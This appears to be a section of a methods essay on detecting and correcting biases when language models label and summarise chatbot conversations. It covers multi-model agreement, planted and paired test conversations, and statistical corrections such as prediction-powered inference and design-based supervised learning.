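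Even a real link between Claude's warmth and users' happiness would not show that the warmth makes people happy. Cheerful users may prompt warmer replies, and a conversation about consciousness may both interest the user and make Claude seem eccentric.

### When three labellers agree

An obvious way to address worries about Claude labelling Claude is to repeat the labelling with other companies' models. Kwon and Zou (2026) did this in a similar case. Their paper, *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, studied what models write when given almost no instructions. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B wrote some of the texts and labelled their subjects, so to check for bias, Kwon and Zou had Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 4.5 Opus label 32,768 of the same texts.

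The top five categories were largely the same for all three labellers. Any two labellers assigned the same category to 72 to 75% of the texts, and all three agreed on 63%. Many disagreements were between neighbouring subjects, such as medicine and biology. All three labellers also classified more than half of the GPT-OSS models' output as mathematics or programming, so this result did not depend on a GPT-OSS model describing its own family.

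However, these labels described subjects, not conduct. Kwon and Zou also had models rate the difficulty of the mathematics and programming texts, which requires more judgement. The overall pattern held, but the differences between model families were smaller in Gemini's ratings than in Claude's. Kwon and Zou had no reliable human labels for comparison.

Suppose the true share of conversations with some feature is *p*, and labeller *m* reports *p* + *c* + *d*ₘ, where *c* is an error that all the labellers share and *d*ₘ is labeller *m*'s own error. Two labellers' results differ by *d*₁ − *d*₂. Close agreement therefore shows that their individual errors are similar, but it doesn't limit the size of *c*, which cancels out. For example, if 20% of users felt uneasy and three labellers reported 11, 12 and 13%, they would agree to within two points but miss about two-fifths of the uneasy users.

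Voting has the same weakness. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025) counted a human-like behaviour as present if at least two of three judge models, from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, marked it. The vote removes a mistake that only one judge makes but keeps any mistake that two share. Shared mistakes are likely because, as Pombal and colleagues note, most models are probably related to some degree through similar training data or training on one another's output.

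Models can agree with one another more than people do. On the 50 transcripts that both had labelled, Parikh's six models had a chance-corrected agreement score of 0.66, compared with 0.46 for three people. Parikh warns that "reliability is not validity". In the robot study, for example, models from two companies made the same mistake about comfort, which was discovered only because the people in the conversations had said how they felt.

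## How can these biases be detected and corrected?

Chatbot users, unlike the older adults in the robot study, rarely leave a record of how they felt. To find a mistake that several models share, someone usually has to compare the labels with the conversations, and a company that has promised its users privacy may not allow that.

### When nobody may read the conversations

The outside researchers in Anthropic's 2026 pilot could not read the conversations, and Anthropic's staff do not see them either when they use the tool for research. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes errors from badly phrased questions hard to catch.

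The pilot's workaround was to test the questions on WildChat first. Each group could then revise its questions once more before the legal and privacy reviews and the run on Claude's traffic. Any mistake introduced in that last revision could reach the real run without a test to catch it.

Questions that had worked well on WildChat sometimes gave misleading categories on Claude's traffic, because the mix of conversations was different. For example, a classifier for frustration might wrongly flag 1% of casual conversations and 20% of those about business documents, where words like "urgent" and "unacceptable" are routine. If business documents made up 10% of the test data and 40% of the real traffic, the same classifier would wrongly flag 2.9% of conversations in the test data and 8.6% in the real traffic.

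Researchers who know the error rate for each kind of conversation can reweight the test results to match the real mix, except for kinds that the test data lacks. WildChat also overestimates programming, by four to seven times relative to a broader sample, according to one of the papers called *How People Use ChatGPT*. The same dataset can therefore be too casual to represent one group of users and too technical to represent another.

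OpenAI's researchers never saw users' messages in their 2025 study, but they checked their classifiers on WildChat. They also labelled 100,000 WildChat messages and published the labels, so outsiders can look for mistakes.

Conversations that users agree to share are closer to real traffic. Anthropic compared Claude's labels with people's for an earlier study, and the labels agreed 93.9% of the time on whether a conversation was about creating content, 89.8% on whether Claude pushed back, and 84.3% on the type of emotional conversation. But people who share their conversations may differ from people who don't, particularly when the subject is embarrassing.

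### Conversations with known answers

Testers can avoid the privacy problem by writing conversations whose content and severity they know, mixing them into a dataset and checking where the tool puts each one. This reveals missed cases, which nobody can find by reading only the conversations under one label.

Clio's 2024 validation used planted conversations, but every category was common and Claude had written all the text. A harder test would hide 50 threatening conversations, written by people and ranging from mild to severe, among 10,000 ordinary ones. A count of 150 threats would indicate false alarms, and a cluster of threats named "Draft personal messages" would indicate softening. Even if the tool handled all 50 correctly, its true failure rate could still be as high as 7% by the Wilson formula.

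A planted test can only detect problems that the testers thought of. If an evasive model writes the conversations, the tool may appear to soften very little because they contained little to soften.

Outsiders cannot easily run this test on a company's live traffic. Anthropic judged it impractical to distort a study by planting conversations, because an outsider would not know the sample's dates and random selection would leave out most of the planted conversations. The company would have to add the test conversations after drawing the sample.

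Paired conversations are better for isolating the cause of a bias. The testers write two versions that differ only in language, tone or severity. A facet about the task should give the same answer for a polite request and a rude one, while a facet about threats should distinguish a complaint from a threat. Suppose a classifier looks for threats in 200 English conversations and their Japanese translations. If it finds a threat only in the English version of *b* pairs and only in the Japanese version of *c* pairs, McNemar's test gives

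χ² = (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*).

With *b* = 30 and *c* = 12, the result is 7.7. A classifier that treated the languages alike would give a result above 3.84 only about one time in 20, so this one probably misses more threats in Japanese. The test can't detect an error that affects both versions equally, such as missing every threat in both languages.

To measure softening directly, one group of people can rate the severity of the conversations from 1 to 5, while a second group rates only the summaries and a third rates only the cluster names. The average change in rating at each step shows where the descriptions become milder or harsher. If individual changes have a standard deviation of one point, about 200 conversations will give an 80% chance of detecting an average change of 0.2. The raters should be people, because some small models failed to notice when paraphrases had become milder.

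Two precautions make the results easier to interpret. Any two-sentence description may seem less severe than several pages of abuse, so the testers should have people write some of the summaries. If the model's summaries are milder than theirs, the difference isn't due to length. The testers also need a separate set of ratings to sort conversations into mild and severe. Otherwise, conversations that one rater scored too high by chance will seem to have become milder. Even with these precautions, the test won't detect a summary that is suitably severe but describes the wrong subject.

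### Changing one part at a time

The simplest check is to run the tool more than once on the same data. Any difference between the runs is due to chance. If a topic's share varies between 3 and 5% over five runs, a rise from 4 to 5% the following month is no evidence that users have changed. This check can't detect a bias that recurs in every run.

Rewording the facet shows whether the result depends on an arbitrary choice of words. Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) reports a test on 1,800 conversations that users had agreed to share. Claude estimated how long each task would take a person without AI, and the researchers varied the description of that person, using phrases such as "employee with appropriate skills" and "skilled professional". The estimates from different wordings correlated at 0.89 to 0.93.

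Answers that agree across different wordings of a prompt can still be wrong. On 1,000 software tasks for which developers had recorded their time, Claude's estimates had a rank correlation of only 0.44 with the recorded times, compared with 0.50 for the developers' own estimates. Claude saw just each task's title and description, which is less information than a whole conversation provides.

In other research, changing the prompt wording or the model has changed the conclusions. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, used 18 models to repeat 37 text-labelling tasks from 21 published social science studies. They tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups, such as whether one party's manifestos were more right-wing than another's. Even the best models led to a wrong conclusion in about 31% of cases.

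Baumann and colleagues found that a researcher who chose freely among the models and a few paraphrased prompts could have reported a false effect for 94.4% of the hypotheses where none existed. For 68.3% of the real effects, some combination of model and prompt reversed the direction. Analysts should therefore choose the wording before they see the results and publish every wording they tried. The choice of prompt explained less than 1% of the variation in the risk of a wrong conclusion, so no style of prompt solved the problem.

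Changing the labeller can reveal biases specific to one model. To find the source of a difference, testers should first give the same summaries to a new labeller, then replace the summariser. If they change both at once, they won't know which model caused the difference.

Combining several labellers' answers can still give biased estimates, because different models' errors are correlated, as *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025) found.

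### Comparing the labels with something else

Researchers can check some judgements against facts from outside the conversation, as METR did in the pilot when it compared Claude's time estimates with known completion times. Anthropic's summary omits the size of the correlation and whether the estimates were generally too high or too low.

An earlier check with another model looked at whether its errors leaned in one direction. METR (2026) had GPT-5 estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for work that seven staff members had done with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Staff also made estimates for 34 of the transcripts. The two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.83 on a logarithmic scale, but GPT-5 gave the longer time in most cases. One likely reason is that GPT-5 tended to count a task as successful if the user left without complaining. Some of the difference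 could also be the staff's error, because their times were estimated rather than recorded.

An analyst can't always fix a bias in a model's estimates by scaling them all down. In Anthropic's test on software tasks, Claude overestimated how long short tasks took and underestimated long ones. Dividing every estimate by the same number would improve the estimates for short tasks but make those for long tasks worse.

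Another independent check is to compare a model's output with counts made without a model. METR compared GPT-5's daily estimates for one staff member with the lines of code that person had committed, and the lines explained about 46% of the variation. For chatbot conversations, the ordinary code that already counts turns could also count words, without anybody reading the text.

Suppose the phrase "hurt you" appears in 30% of the conversations in a cluster called "Draft personal messages", but in almost none in other clusters about letters. Authorised staff would then have good reason to check whether the label had been softened. Word counts are much less useful for sarcasm, misspellings and languages that the word list doesn't cover. They can also produce false alarms, since a crime novel may contain the same phrase.

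If people are allowed to read the conversations, asking them to match labels to conversations can reveal labels that are vague or that soften the content. The readers should not know which label the tool chose, and "none of these" should be an option. If they prefer a harsher label than the tool's for 40 of 200 conversations and a milder one for only ten, the tool's labels are probably too mild. However, the best label offered may still omit half of what the user wanted.

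### Correcting a count

Once a hand-read sample has revealed a bias, the analyst can use the same sample to correct the totals. This works better with fixed categories than with clusters, because a person can apply a fixed category's definition to any conversation, whereas a cluster has no definition beyond its name, and its borders change with every run. Anthropic recommends fixed categories for counting and clusters for description.

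*How People Use ChatGPT*, a study of donated conversations from four countries, shows how far off an uncorrected count can be. One of the researchers labelled 194 conversations without knowing the model's labels. The category "Expressing" was for people who stated views or feelings without asking for anything. The model found 78% of the conversations that the researcher had labelled "Expressing", but the researcher had given that label to only 35% of the conversations the model put in the category. The model therefore used the label about 2.2 times as often as the researcher did (0.78/0.35).

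Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced a general method for combining many machine-made labels with a small number of trusted ones. To estimate a share, the analyst calculates

(1/*N*) Σⱼ *m*ⱼ + (1/*n*) Σᵢ (*h*ᵢ − *m*ᵢ).

Here *m* is the model's answer and *h* is the human reader's, each 1 for yes and 0 for no. The first average covers all *N* conversations, and the second covers the *n* that somebody has read. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) explains that the model's average in the sample has the same expected value as its average over all *N*. The model's bias therefore cancels out on average, leaving the share that the human readers would have found if they had read everything.

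Suppose a model flags 12% of 100,000 conversations as attempts at deception. People read a random 500 of them. The model has flagged 60 of these and the people flag 35, with 30 in common. The corrected estimate is

0.12 + (35 − 60)/500 = 0.07, or 7%.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the variance of such an estimate, which can be written as

*p*(1 − *p*)/*N* + (*d* − (*p* − θ)²)/*n*,

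where *p* is the share that the model flags, θ is the true share, and *d* is the share of conversations on which the person and the model disagree. In the example they disagree on 35 of the 500, so *d* is 0.07. The 95% interval runs from about 4.7 to 9.3%.

The human labels alone would have given the same estimate with a slightly narrower interval, 4.8 to 9.2%. The model made so many errors that its 100,000 labels did not improve the estimate. If it had flagged 8% of all conversations and 40 of those in the sample, including 33 of the 35 real cases, the corrected interval would have been 5.8 to 8.2%.

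*PPI++* (2023) avoids this waste by giving the model's labels a weight λ:

λ(1/*N*) Σⱼ *m*ⱼ + (1/*n*) Σᵢ (*h*ᵢ − λ*m*ᵢ).

A weight of 0 ignores the model and a weight of 1 gives the original correction. The best weight is close to the covariance of the human and model labels divided by the variance of the model labels, which is about 0.49 here. The resulting interval is 5.2 to 8.8%. Without the model, people would have to read about 810 conversations to get an interval that narrow.

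Design-based supervised learning, introduced in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023), lets the analyst choose some conversations for reading more often than others, provided that the chances are known and none is zero. Each conversation gets the corrected value

*g*ᵢ + (*r*ᵢ/πᵢ)(*h*ᵢ − *g*ᵢ),

where *g*ᵢ is a prediction of the human label, *r*ᵢ is 1 if somebody read the conversation and 0 if not, and πᵢ was its chance of selection. In the example, people could read 250 of the 12,000 flagged conversations and 250 of the 88,000 others. Each flagged conversation they read would then represent 48, and each of the others would represent 352. At the same error rates, they would find about 125 real cases among the flagged conversations and three among the rest, so the total would be 125 × 48 + 3 × 352 = 7,056.

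| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Model's labels alone | 12% | 11.8 to 12.2% |
| 500 human labels alone | 7% | 4.8 to 9.2% |
| Original correction | 7% | 4.7 to 9.3% |
| Correction with λ = 0.49 | 7% | 5.2 to 8.8% |
| 250 flagged and 250 unflagged | 7.1% | 5.7 to 8.5% |

The worst estimate in the table has the narrowest interval, because that interval accounts for chance but not for bias. The last row's interval is only approximate, since it depends heavily on three missed cases. Finding a fourth missed case would raise that row's estimate by about a third of a percentage point.

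For the first four rows, an analyst needs only four totals from the 500 sampled conversations: 30 that both the person and the model flagged, 30 that only the model flagged, five that only the person flagged, and 435 that neither flagged. A few authorised employees could read the conversations and supply these totals without showing the text to anyone else. Anthropic allowed limited reading of this kind when it validated Clio.

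The hand-read sample must be drawn at random from the conversations being counted, so a sample from WildChat can't correct a figure for Claude. Comparing groups also requires enough human labels from each group, because the model may make more mistakes in Japanese than in English, for example. Rare topics need far larger samples, since 500 random conversations would probably include no examples of a topic that occurs in one in 1,000.

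### How well do the corrections work?

*Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues, 2025) compared design-based supervised learning with prediction-powered inference on four collections of text, with labels from four models. On average, both methods gave more accurate estimates than the expert labels alone. Design-based supervised learning usually did better than prediction-powered inference, but on a collection of misinformation it did worse than the expert labels alone, and the researchers could not explain why. Both methods became unstable with fewer than 200 expert labels. Estimating prevalence may require fewer labels, because it involves only a single share, while the study estimated how features of a text related to its label, which is harder.

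Corrections can also make real differences harder to detect. Baumann and colleagues found that corrections reduced false positives to the intended rate but raised the share of missed real effects by up to 60 percentage points. Using 100 human labels alone gave a false positive rate of about 10%, compared with 30 to 40% when researchers mixed human and model labels without a correction. Someone deciding whether to announce a surprising trend might accept more misses than someone searching for a dangerous new use of a chatbot.

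Some of the lost precision might be recovered by keeping the model's probabilities as well as its final labels, since a model records "yes" whether it is 51% or 99% sure. According to *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026), keeping the probabilities can materially affect how efficiently the human-labelled sample corrects the result.

### When the human readers are wrong

All these methods treat the human label as correct, but people often disagree. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026) had two people label conversations by the area of life they concerned, without seeing the model's labels. Agreement among the two people and the model, corrected for chance, was 0.605, and the model agreed with one of them more often than the two agreed with each other. Agreement on judgements, such as the quality of an interaction, can be far lower. Thoughtful Technologist's post *How People Use ChatGPT*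 puts agreement between the people who checked OpenAI's classifiers at 0.46 for topics and 0.13 for interaction quality.

Human readers can also make errors that lean in one direction. For *WhoSaidIt* (2026), annotators looked for clues about a speaker, such as whether the person was vegetarian, in more than 10,000 texts. An expert then re-examined texts on which the labels disagreed. The annotators had rarely applied a label wrongly, but for many labels they had found only about half of the true cases. They probably found a larger share in the texts that the expert did not re-examine.

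If the readers in the deception example also missed half of the real cases, the true count would be 70 rather than their 35, and the true share would be 14%. Correcting the estimate from 12% to 7% would then have made it less accurate.

Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, measured the effect of human labelling mistakes in a simulation with 50,000 items. In the scenario they considered realistic, two people labelled about a tenth of the items, and the analyst treated the majority label as correct. The prevalence estimates were close to the truth on average, but the 95% intervals contained the true value only 57% of the time. They were too narrow because they did not account for the labelling mistakes.

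Chew and Williams propose that an expert review a random sample of the cases that two people have already labelled. The expert's decisions are used to correct the human labels, which are then used to correct the model's. When an expert reviewed about a quarter of the cases, the intervals contained the true value 95% of the time but were two and a half times as wide. The expert may concentrate on cases where the two people disagreed, but should also check some where they agreed, since both may have made the same mistake. The method does not remove any bias in the expert's own decisions.

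Correcting a cluster's count also doesn't fix a misleading name. In the earlier example of a cluster called "Deceive employers with excuses and forged documents", reading the conversations by hand would reduce the count from 100 to 28, but the name would still give the three forgeries as much prominence as the 25 small lies. Someone who had read the conversations would have to rename the cluster or publish the breakdown beside the name.
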